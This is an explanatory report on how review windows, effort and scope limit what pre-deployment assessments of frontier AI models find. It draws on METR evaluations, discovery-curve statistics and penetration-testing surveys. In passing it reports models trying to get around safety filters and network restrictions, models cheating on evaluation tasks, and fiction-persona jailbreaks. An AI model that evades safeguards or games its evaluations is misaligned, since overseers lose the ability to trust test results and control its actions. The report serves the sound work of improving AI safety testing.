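# How Review Time and Scope Shape What Pre-Deployment AI Assessments Find

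## What a pre-deployment assessment is and what limits it

In a pre-deployment assessment, the developer or outsiders test an AI model or system before its release for anything that could do serious harm once the public can use it. The model is the trained neural network, and the system is the model plus what surrounds it in use, such as a chat interface, filters and connections to other software. Most assessments are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A finding is any distinct flaw, dangerous capability or harmful behaviour that the testers record.

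Most assessments last days or weeks, and outside testers agree with the developer beforehand on what they will examine. This makes a short list of findings hard to interpret. The model may have few flaws, the testers may have run out of time, or the flaws may lie outside the agreed scope.

### Who does the testing, and what they look for

Developers do most pre-deployment assessment themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, the company ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. Its staff generally test several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and judge the release candidate partly by the trend across them. No outsider has access to a model for that long. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the usual argument for involving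 outsiders anyway, which is that developers work fast and under commercial pressure and are therefore prone to blind spots.

Some outside assessors work for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Others work for independent organisations, such as METR, a non-profit that measures how much work a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Developers also contract individual experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biology scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that refuses nothing, then scored how much its guidance would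 have helped a novice.

All these people look for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and misbehaviour that nobody asked for. Dangerous capabilities include helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. Testers measure them by setting tasks and counting successes, or by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search. They find weak safeguards through red teaming, in which they try to make a system fail, as an adversary would. Misbehaviour includes deceiving a user or cheating on a task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, for example, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

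A poor score on a capability test may reflect poor testing. To draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, sometimes train the model further, and build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a motivated attacker might get out of a model. If elicitation stops early, the assessment will understate the danger and look reassuring.

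### One assessment from agreement to report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, is unusually well documented, so it serves to show the stages.

METR first signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published give an idea of the terms in such agreements. They treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require the assessor to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results. METR takes no money for this work but accepts model access and tokens (the units of text by which developers measure use), according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs (METR, 2026), which presumably makes it harder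 to bring in a colleague for the last few days.

Then came access, which did not arrive all at once. METR gives these dates:

- 4 November: an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: a version of that checkpoint with visible reasoning. On the same day METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, including whether training could have taught the model to hide information and whether OpenAI knew of techniques that would sharply raise its scores.
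- 7 November: a second checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI's answers to the most important questions.
- 11 November: word that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- 12 November: word that a bug might have affected this checkpoint, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- 14 November: METR's draft goes to OpenAI for review.

METR published its report on 19 November. Except for some results labelled as coming from the early checkpoint, everything in the report postdates the bug notice. The two-week evaluation therefore rests mostly on data from one week at most, and the draft went out two days after the notice.

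The evaluators connected the model to their harness and allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget they had ever used. They tested it on 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which METR had estimates of how long a skilled person would need. They then fitted a curve to the successes and failures to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The harness mattered a good deal. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, on a somewhat different set of tasks, the estimate fell below an hour.

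Analysis requires people to read the runs. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff reviewed them and confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45. Staff had also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks; removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. These corrections did not change METR's conclusion that the model posed low risk in the areas it examined, but without time to read the runs, METR would have published a different estimate.

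OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Terms differ between agreements. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR (2026) signed off on the final wording. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal material than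 usual, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redaction. A count of published findings therefore leaves out anything removed or withheld before publication.

Publication can also come late. The observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) published on 9 November date from 23 September.

### Window, effort and scope

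The review window, effort and scope are three separate limits on what an assessment can find, and a phrase like "ten days of testing" doesn't distinguish between them. The review window is the calendar time between the evaluator's first access and the date the results are due. Effort is the work done in that window, which can be measured in person-hours, attempts, model runs or computing budget. Scope is which risks and model versions the assessment may examine, and with what tools, access and settings.

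Suppose two organisations each get the same model for ten working days. One assigns a single researcher, who works eight hours a day and runs 40 tasks twice each, for a total of 80 person-hours and 80 attempts. The other assigns ten researchers working the same hours, who run the same 40 tasks twenty times each, for a total of 800 person-hours and 800 attempts. Both can truthfully report a ten-day review, although the second put in ten times the effort.

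Reviews can also differ in the evidence they use. METR had access to both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. METR reports that its evaluation of Opus 5.5 relied mainly on the model's performance on long, difficult tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and ran only a few tests of its own. A much larger computing budget can also make little difference to the results. In the Codex-Max evaluation, raising the budget from 5 million to 32 million tokens per attempt multiplied the potential computing cost by more than six but improved the results only modestly.

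Access dates can also make a testing window look longer than it was. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list the blogger miclchen compiled from public statements with AI help, cautions that an evaluator who got access seven days before a launch did not necessarily have seven days to evaluate. According to one entry, CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a one-week window that included "at least 2–3 days" of red teaming.

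Extra staff can only partly make up for a short window, because some steps have to wait for others. METR waited five days for OpenAI's answers, and more researchers would not have shortened the wait. AISI plans its testing in tiers. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of manual work, and a worrying result there leads to a deeper investigation, which can take several weeks and may include studies with human participants. An evaluator with one week would see the first worrying result but have no time to follow it up. AISI saves time during the window by writing and reviewing its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it gets access to the model.

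More time does little for an evaluator who has no useful tests left to run. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, it used a deliberately minimal set of 38 hard software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to establish one. METR concluded that it would need to build more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Running the same 38 tasks for another month would not have changed that.

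Scope is a different kind of limit because more time or staff cannot overcome it. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR did not assess whether the model's aims matched its developer's, its potential for misuse, or its ability to persuade. METR had assessed sabotage of the developer's own work for GPT-5 but left it out for Codex-Max, partly because a convincing answer might have required much deeper collaboration with OpenAI. Scope also includes access, which ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worries that future models might learn to misbehave in ways the developer's monitoring does not detect. It calls this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

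### Why software security is the natural comparison

A study of how findings build up with time would ideally use hundreds of AI assessments with recorded hours and dated findings, but no such collection is public. For many models, as miclchen notes, nobody has disclosed even how long the outside testing lasted.

Software security has much longer records than AI testing. For decades companies have paid for penetration tests, in which a contractor attacks a computer system within an agreed time and scope. Many also run bug bounties, which are standing or time-limited offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. In both fields, people search for an unknown number of flaws in a target whose limits someone else has set, and they usually stop because the time or money has run out. AI testers have borrowed a good deal from security, including red teaming and the "capture the flag" exercises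 that AISI uses, in which a model has to find a marker hidden in a target computer system. Anthropic counts a bug bounty among the protections around Opus 5. The comparison is therefore reasonable, but the fields differ in three ways that affect how one counts findings.

Models respond probabilistically. An attack that works on a piece of software will usually work again on the same version, whereas a model may refuse a request many times and then comply. Apollo Research (2026) describes AI agents as "non-deterministic" and gives this as one reason they are harder to predict and verify. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously harmful, and it never did. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that did the harmful thing in one run out of ten would still show no harmful behavior in ten independent runs about 35% of the time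 (0.9 to the tenth power). Testers therefore have to spend effort repeating tests as well as inventing new ones.

Many findings about models are also matters of degree. Security flaws vary in severity, but an intruder usually either gets in or doesn't, while capabilities have no such natural threshold. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at around 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considers none of the three a robust measurement. Whether such a result counts as a finding depends on where someone sets the threshold, so the number of findings can change even if the model doesn't.

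Finally, developers often cannot fix one flaw in a model on its own. A programmer can usually correct ordinary software by changing the lines at fault, and the next tester will not run into that flaw again. A model's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical weights acting together, and developers can rarely trace a bad answer to a few of them. They can train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, or add safeguards around it. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), access controls and rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. A fix of this kind might stop a whole family of attacks, or only the wording that someone reported. Nobody knows how many flaws it removes, whereas a software patch removes roughly one. A new checkpoint delivered halfway through the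 review may also have a different set of flaws.

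## The mathematics of how findings accumulate

Testers tend to find many flaws in the first days of an assessment and fewer each day after that. The slowdown might mean that few flaws remain, or only that the remaining ones are hard to find. Basic probability theory shows that these two situations are very different, but that early results can easily make one look like the other.

### From detection rates to a discovery curve

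Each flaw i has a detection rate λᵢ (lambda), the chance per unit of effort that a given method finds it. If effort is measured in days of work at a steady pace, a flaw with a rate of 0.05 a day takes 20 days to find on average.

To get the chance that testers have still missed this flaw after t days, cut the t days into m equal slices. The chance of missing it in one slice is about 1 − λᵢt/m, and the chance of missing it in all of them is that number multiplied by itself m times. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches e^(−λᵢt), where e is the constant 2.718. So the chance that the testers have found the flaw by day t is 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct findings:

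D(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt))

This sum, plotted against t, is the discovery curve. The sum holds even if some flaws are related, because averages add up regardless. But it requires each rate to stay constant, and real testers often break that condition. Miller (1986) showed in *Exponential order statistic models of software reliability growth* that several well-known models of how programmers find bugs are special cases of this approach, differing in how they distribute the rates.

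The slope of the curve is the expected number of new findings per day, Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt), which always falls over time. The actual number may rise by chance for a day or two, but a longer rise probably means the testing has changed, such as in the tools, the access or the testers' ideas.

### Equal rates lead to a ceiling

If all N flaws have the same rate λ, the formula simplifies to N(1 − e^(−λt)). Each day's work finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, so the curve flattens towards N. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed a model of software failures with this shape, and it became a standard one.

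Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted nearly the same curve to 11 studies of user interfaces. Their unit of effort was one person, either a test user or an expert reviewer, so they wrote the number of problems found by i people as N(1 − (1 − λ)^i). The average λ was 0.31, at which five people find 84% of the problems. The popular advice to test with five users comes roughly from this result. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that five users find 85% of only those problems that affect at least 31% of users, given the tasks in the test. The share of all problems that five users find is unknown.

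The detection rate also depends on who is looking. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three groups reviewed the same telephone banking system. The fitted λ was 0.21 for people with no usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. The fitted ceiling also differed, at 12 problems for the untrained group and 16 for the others. A detection rate therefore depends on the flaw, the method, and the tester, and the ceiling reflects how many problems that kind of tester can find.

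### Unequal rates lead to a long tail

Now suppose a model has 140 flaws within the scope of an assessment. Ten are easy to find, at 0.5 a day. Thirty are harder, at 0.05. The other 100 are rare, at 0.002, so each of them takes 500 days on average to turn up. The formula gives these expected results:

| | Day 5 | Day 20 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws found (of 10) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
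| Harder flaws found (of 30) | 6.6 | 19.0 | 28.5 |
| Rare flaws found (of 100) | 1.0 | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| Total found (of 140) | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| New findings per day | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

By day 60 the testers get one new finding every four days. They have found all the easy flaws and nearly all the harder ones, but about 89 of the 100 rare flaws remain, and finding even half of the 100 would take nearly a year. With new findings so infrequent, the testers could reasonably think they are almost done.

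If the same 140 flaws all had the average rate, about 0.048 a day, the testers would expect to find 30, 86 and 132 of them over the same three periods. Spreading the rates out cuts the expected 60-day total from 132 to 50.

A tester who assumes equal rates will also underestimate how many flaws remain. The equal-rates curve that passes exactly through the results for days 5 and 20 levels off at about 36 flaws, but by day 60 the testers have found 14 more than that.

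Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they argued that a single rate would do because random events with different rates add up to random events with the combined rate. That holds only if repeat sightings of the same problem count. Once testers have found the easy problems, only the harder ones can produce new findings. Nielsen and Landauer's curves fit well over the first 15 or so people, but they also found that the model slightly underestimated the number of problems in most interfaces, as unequal rates would cause it to do.

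The best evidence on how rates vary in practice comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional vulnerability required exponentially more machines, or exponentially more time on the same machines. Code coverage behaved in much the same way, or worse. The researchers estimated the effect of adding machines by speeding up their recorded runs on paper, without allowing for coordination overhead, so the true number needed is, if anything, higher. A seven-day experiment cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) fits the pattern, with coverage growing roughly as the logarithm of time.

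This follows from the discovery curve. After t days, testers have probably found the flaws with rates well above 1/t and missed those with rates well below it. Doubling the effort halves this threshold. If the rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each doubling reveals about the same number of new flaws, so the next batch of findings takes as much effort as all the work before it. Böhme and Falk reproduced their results in a simulation with rates like these. They note that the law depends on this spread and fails if all flaws are equally likely or only one remains.

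Finding the same things again is easier than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines could make as many programs crash in under a minute as one machine did in almost six hours. So if a large second team quickly reproduces the first team's findings, that is only weak evidence about what both teams have missed.

AI models show a similar spread. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed data in which attackers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all the requests fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. (If that power is one half, halving the share of requests that the model has never answered takes four times as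 many attempts.) The average fell slowly because a minority of requests had tiny success rates. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such minority. Attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, and the slow decline did not appear.

This supports using unequal rates for models, but the evidence is narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues had a fixed list of requests and knew exactly which ones had not yet succeeded, whereas a tester looking for unknown flaws has no such list.

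### Flaws that no amount of time will find

If the testers' method cannot reach a flaw, its detection rate is zero, and the formula gives 1 − e⁰, which is zero for every t. If the example had 50 more flaws that show up only when the model can browse the web, and the testers had no web access, no number in the table would change, even after ten years. Extra time helps testers find a flaw with a rate of 0.002 but not one with a rate of zero, and on day 60 the two cases look much the same to testers who have seen neither flaw.

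An agreed scope can deliberately set the detection rate for some kinds of flaw to zero, and a tester's method can do the same unintentionally. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models' reports from repeated runs over the same programs with those of Snyk's own commercial code scanner. One configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 matched all of the scanner's findings on SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database) but none of them on insecure transport or cross-site request forgery (making a user's browser send unwanted requests). The results show that a kind of flaw can be formally in scope and still have a detection rate close to zero for a particular tester. They don't show which tool is better, because Snyk sells the scanner and used its findings as the right answers.

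A bug's chance of being found can be temporarily zero. If a program crashes at its login screen, nobody can find the bugs behind the login until a programmer fixes the crash, no matter how much more they test the same version. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) compares such bugs to rooms behind a closed door.

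### Estimating what remains

Testers can learn something about the flaws they have missed from how often they have found each known one. If almost every known flaw has turned up many times, probably few others that are as easy to find remain, but if most have turned up only once, there are probably many more. The 15 users who tested an office software package for Nielsen and Landauer encountered 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person, so a sixteenth user would very likely have found something new.

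#### Good–Turing: the chance that the next observation is new

The chance that the next observation will be of something new can be estimated by the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. Alan Turing worked out this basic estimate while breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the demonstration and nobody has recovered it, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

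If testers detect each flaw i at a constant rate λᵢ per day, the chance that they have seen it exactly once by day t is λᵢt·e^(−λᵢt). Summing this over all flaws and dividing by t gives Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt), the slope of the discovery curve. The number of flaws seen exactly once, divided by the days worked, therefore estimates the number of new findings per day, without any assumption about the total number of flaws.

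By day 20 of the example, the testers can expect 134 sightings, including repeats, and about 15 flaws seen exactly once. The chance that the next sighting is a new flaw is therefore about 15/134, or 11%. By day 60 it is below 4%, even though the testers have yet to find 90 of the 140 flaws, because the rare flaws are numerous but together account for only 3% of sightings.

Which of the two numbers matters depends on the danger. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a developer releasing software should care about the chance that a user meets an unknown bug, since ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The Good–Turing figure, which they offer as a cautious upper bound on that chance, is cautious only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

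Their reading also holds only if the observations come from ordinary use of the software, and red teams don't behave like ordinary users. For an AI assessment, the figure describes what the same testers will see next. An attacker who searches hard for one rare flaw will detect it at a different rate.

The Good–Turing estimate is also more reliable with a larger sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee on its error. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 independent observations. For the 134 sightings in the example, the margin is about 45 points, which is too wide to be much use. The actual error will usually be much smaller than that worst case, but an estimate based on a fuzzer's millions of inputs is still much more reliable than one based on a red team's few dozen reports.

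#### Chao's lower bound: how many flaws there are at least

The statistician Anne Chao devised a way to estimate the total. Let S be the number of distinct flaws found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimate is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

If all flaws have the same rate, the second term is exactly the expected number that nobody has seen. If the rates differ, the true number is larger, so on average the formula gives a minimum. Putting the expected counts from the worked example into the formula shows how far below the truth it can be:

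| | Day 5 | Day 20 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings, including repeats | 34 | 134 | 402 |
| Flaws seen exactly once | 8.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Flaws seen exactly twice | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Chance that the next sighting is new | 27% | 11% | 4% |
| Chao's estimate of the total (truth: 140) | 29 | 53 | 65 |

The estimate more than doubles over the 55 days but is still less than half the true total of 140. On day 20, the testers have found 33 flaws and the estimate is 53. A tester who took 53 as a best guess would think the job was 62% finished, when it is 23% finished. The estimate is correct as a minimum, and somewhat useful because it is well above the 33 flaws already found.

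*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought both estimates from ecology to software testing. Most insect species in a rain forest are rare, so an ecologist's sample misses many of them, and testers have the same difficulty. Böhme treats each program input as a captured insect and the path that the input takes through the code as its species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. By Chao's estimate, the fuzzer had covered 77.6% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours, about 98% after 24 hours and 99.7% after a week. Böhme suggests that it would be reasonable to stop after 24 hours, since six more days added only about two percentage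 points.

The record looks a bit less consistent in absolute numbers. The percentages imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours, 5,200 at 24 hours and 5,400 at the end of the week. By then the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, nearly 200 more than the 24-hour estimate of the total. That error is small for most purposes, but a tester who relied on the estimate would have stopped too early if one of those 200 paths was dangerous.

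#### Capture–recapture: comparing two teams

Two teams that test the same model separately can estimate the total number of flaws from how much their lists overlap. Say one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 30% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 15 / 0.3, or 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 6. The teams found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

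Ecologists developed the method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults a group of inspectors has missed. The method is imprecise with lists this short. A standard correction for small counts lowers the estimate to 47, with a standard error of about 10, so the data are consistent with any total from the 29 already found to the high sixties.

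Unequal rates bias this estimate downwards too, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss most of the rare ones. If two teams each spent 20 days on the model with 140 flaws, each would expect to find 33, with 22 in common, and the estimate would be 49.

### When testers break the assumptions

All these estimates rely on constant rates, independent observations and a clear idea of what counts as one flaw. An AI assessment usually violates all three assumptions to some degree. Reviewers can often predict whether this will make an estimate too high or too low, even if they can't predict by how much.

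Testers learn as they work. When a red teamer discovers a new trick, many flaws become easier to detect, and a forecast based on earlier results will be too low. The fuzzer AFL learns in a crude way, by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements within another five minutes, but it covered 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point, so the method did well except when the fuzzer had a breakthrough. In a three-month run on another program, Böhme and Falk also saw coverage start climbing faster again after a slow phase. Practitioners who commented on their study also pointed out that testers learn, and one noted that better methods can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

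Learning also distorts the record of repeats. If a tester keeps using a trick that works, repeats pile up, the share of flaws seen once falls, and the Good–Turing estimate comes out too low. If testers sensibly avoid what they have already found, repeats become scarce and the estimate comes out too high. In the extreme case, where they record each flaw only once, the Good–Turing estimate is 100% however thorough the testing was, and Chao's formula divides by zero. Assessors therefore have to log repeats if they want to use these estimates.

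Two teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools will find many of the same flaws, which lowers the estimate of the total. With 10 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimate in the example falls from 50 to 30, which would leave only 5 flaws to find.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested how far capture–recapture can err when its sources share blind spots. Theodoro, who works on a commercial AI gateway, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, in a setting where the true count was known. In the main experiment, the two logs of network activity lost records during the same outages, much as two similar teams miss the same problems. With only those logs, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs (Theodoro excluded another 23 because of technical problems).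 The estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of roughly 330, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide, and the error could not be detected from the output. When Theodoro added a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Although logs differ from red teams, the same arithmetic applies, and it suggests that a second team is more informative if it works differently from the first.

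If a manager gives two teams separate areas to cover, the error goes the other way. Their findings will hardly overlap, so the estimate will be far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where researchers searched for citations once by label and once by name. Authors need only one of the two to make a citation, so the lists overlapped little and the estimated total was too high.

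Sharing discoveries helps testers find more, but it also makes their findings a worse basis for estimating what they missed. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that shared their discoveries with each other covered far more code than 32 that worked alone.

**Flaws differ in severity.** These formulas count every flaw equally, whether it is a minor embarrassment or a recipe for a weapon. Nielsen and Landauer cite earlier work in which severe usability problems were easier to find than mild ones, slightly so for expert reviewers and much more so for test users. Where that holds, the remaining flaws are milder than those already found, and a raw count overstates the remaining danger. It may well not hold for AI models, because developers work hardest to suppress the worst behaviour, and any that remains is probably rare and hard to trigger. In that case, a count of the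 remaining flaws, or a low chance that the next sighting will reveal a new one, understates the danger. Estimating the severe flaws separately would help in principle, but there are usually too few of them to support an estimate.

**Finding some flaws can lead a reviewer to miss others.** A tester who has found several problems may stop looking. AI reviewers do this too, which matters as they take over more of the testing. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files with known vulnerabilities. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, and 46% when each had nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) calls this "count bias". Anyone who measures a reviewer's detection rate by planting single flaws will overestimate the share it finds in a target with many, and underestimate what remains.

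**Findings are hard to count.** Suppose one tester gets a model to explain how to make a poison by posing as a novelist, and another does it by posing as a screenwriter. This might be one flaw or two. If the assessors split findings finely, the overlap falls, more flaws are seen only once, and the estimates of what remains go up. If they merge similar findings, the estimates go down. The two-team estimate is especially sensitive because it divides by the overlap, which is small. If a stricter definition of a match cut the number of flaws found by both teams from 6 to 3, the estimated total would double to 100.

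False findings push the estimates up, because a mistake by one tester is unlikely to turn up again. In Snyk's tests, AI models reported 161 problems that its own scanner had not. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 appeared in all five. The large number that appeared only once could mean that many bugs remain undiscovered, but those reports could equally be errors. An assessor would have to check the reports before putting them into any of the formulas.

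There may not be a total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses whether software vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, like fractions, where there is always another one between any two. That seems quite plausible for a language model, since there is no obvious end to the ways of wording a request. If so, a ceiling like Goel and Okumoto's would result from how assessors group their findings. The Good–Turing estimate is safer to use on a model because it requires no ceiling, but assessors still have to decide whether two sightings are of the same thing.

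## What penetration-testing records show about time and scope

Penetration-test records mostly don't show how much an extra week of testing adds, because the findings nearly always stay private and one large vendor's published surveys give totals without the point in a test when each flaw was found. Those surveys contain more information about scope.

### Most tests last a week or two

Rapid7, a vendor of penetration tests, surveyed its own testers about each job. The surveys cover only Rapid7's customers and are at least six years old, so they are best read as a history of what the company sold.

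Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie* (2018) covers 268 tests. Of the 251 with a recorded length, 71% lasted one week. Rapid7 wrote that longer tests tend to uncover more issues, but that a skilled tester can find most of the critical ones within a week, after which the expected return "falls off pretty significantly". This fits a flattening discovery curve, but Rapid7 did not publish the number of findings by test length, so a client could not tell whether a second week would bring half as many findings as the first or a tenth. The claim is probably still some evidence, since a company that bills by the hour has no obvious reason to play down long tests.

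Rapid7 also answers the common complaint that real criminals have no deadline. It argues that most attacks are automated and untargeted and last seconds or minutes, so a test of a week or ten days is generous by comparison. It concedes that a time-limited test is a poor imitation of an intruder who stays in a network for months. For AI models, this concession probably matters more than the argument, because anyone who wants to get past a released model's safeguards can keep trying as long as the model is available.

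Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* reports an average of about 80 contracted hours across 180 tests, with a few outliers at several hundred. The 2018 figure measures the review window, while the 2019 figure measures effort, so the two don't show that tests doubled in length. Two testers working together would use 80 hours in one week, although Rapid7 itself equates 80 hours with two weeks and says the average had been rising slowly. The 2020 edition covers 206 tests and reports a range from about 35 to 150 hours.

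Testers spend some of those hours preparing. In 2020, planning and reconnaissance took about 10% of the time in ordinary network tests. They took as much as 25% in social engineering, where testers trick staff into helping them, and in red-team exercises, which combine several kinds of attack while the client's defences are running. In an 80-hour exercise, testers could spend 20 hours preparing before the first attack.

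A more recent account from another vendor, Pulse Security's *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* (2026), gives no figures but describes how testers work when time is short. Covering a large organisation completely often takes months, and the price alarms the client, so the two sides agree to cut the time or concentrate on certain parts. The testers first map the ways into the system, then check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test the main access controls. After that they try hostile inputs, and they spend any remaining time on everything else. A shortened test at Pulse Security therefore misses mostly the findings that need slow, manual work on the less exposed parts of the system.

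### Results depend on where the tester starts

Rapid7 distinguishes external tests, in which the tester attacks from the internet, from internal ones, in which the tester starts with a connection to the client's own network. Its 2018 results differ a good deal between them:

| Share of 2018 tests in which testers... | All tests | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| exploited at least one software vulnerability | 84% | 96% |
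| abused at least one network misconfiguration | 80% | 96% |
| captured at least one password or other credential | 53% | 86% |

The gap is wider than the table shows because the first column includes the internal tests. Rapid7 gives inconsistent counts of those tests, but its breakdown by type lists 85. If that count is right, testers exploited a vulnerability in roughly 78% of the other tests.

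These percentages also show why such surveys reveal little about the effect of testing time. A test counts as a success once the testers find one vulnerability, however many more they find. If most testers find their first within a day or two, the percentage will be much the same for one-week and four-week tests.

In the 2019 survey, only about a fifth of the external tests ended with access to the internal network. External testers mostly reported information leaks, such as weak encryption, while most of the flaws that let testers take control of a machine turned up in internal tests. Rapid7 attributes the low rate of access largely to cloud hosting. Companies increasingly keep their public websites on someone else's servers, and there is often no clear path from there to the company's own network. More time might have got a few more testers inside, but it would not have helped where no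 path existed.

Clients also tend to forbid denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline, because few want an outage and the damage could spread to neighbouring networks. The surveys therefore can't show how often such attacks would have worked, even though criminals use them.

A case from the 2018 survey shows what a wider scope can add. A client in the utilities and energy sector asked Rapid7 to test an application on an internet-connected device. Tests of such devices usually cover a few small components, but this client let the tester pursue anything related to the product. The tester watched which internet addresses the device contacted, searched for related ones, and found a forgotten test website that required no login. A script on the site contained a username and password that also worked on the live application and gave full administrative control. A tester limited to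 the device would not have been allowed to look at that website, even with months to work.

### How an attack develops

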